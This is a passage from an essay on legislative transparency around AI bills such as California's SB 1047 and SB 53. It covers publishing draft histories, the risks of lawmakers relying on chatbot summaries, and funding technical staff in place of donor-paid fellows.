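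Publishing a bill's draft history would reveal more about who wrote it. The legislator who introduced it could release each text that an outside organisation sent, with its date and the sender's name. For SB 1047, this might have shown which sponsor, if any, had drafted the pricing rule or the shutdown requirement. It would also have shown which of the sponsors' suggestions Wiener rejected, and so how much control the sponsors had.

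A draft history would miss advice given in conversation, and organisations would probably stop putting sensitive requests in writing. Legislators might also hesitate to ask for early drafts if opponents could later quote the abandoned clauses. A legislature could reduce this problem by releasing the drafts only when the bill gets its first hearing. Sponsors can also publish the text they gave the author without waiting for a rule. In Britain, the Trades Union Congress published its AI bill before anyone introduced it.

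Someone still has to read this material. Kansas lawmakers told reporters they had used chatbots to summarise bills before a hearing or vote, according to Startland News' *Kansas lawmakers tasking AI chatbots in the Statehouse* (2026). A summary of SB 53 could easily leave out the definition that excludes most incidents in which nobody gets hurt. A technical specialist on the committee's staff would be more likely to notice that definition and ask who wanted it.

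More staff would not end outside drafting. In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, offices in well-staffed legislatures were more likely to engage with a think tank's material. But Hertel-Fernandez's study of ALEC suggests that well-resourced legislatures depend less on finished bills from outside. Unlike a naming rule, staff cost money every year, but a legislature could hire several AI specialists for the roughly $2 million a year that California's Department of Justice wanted for enforcing SB 53. It should not fill the posts with fellows whose salaries come from the donors behind the bills.
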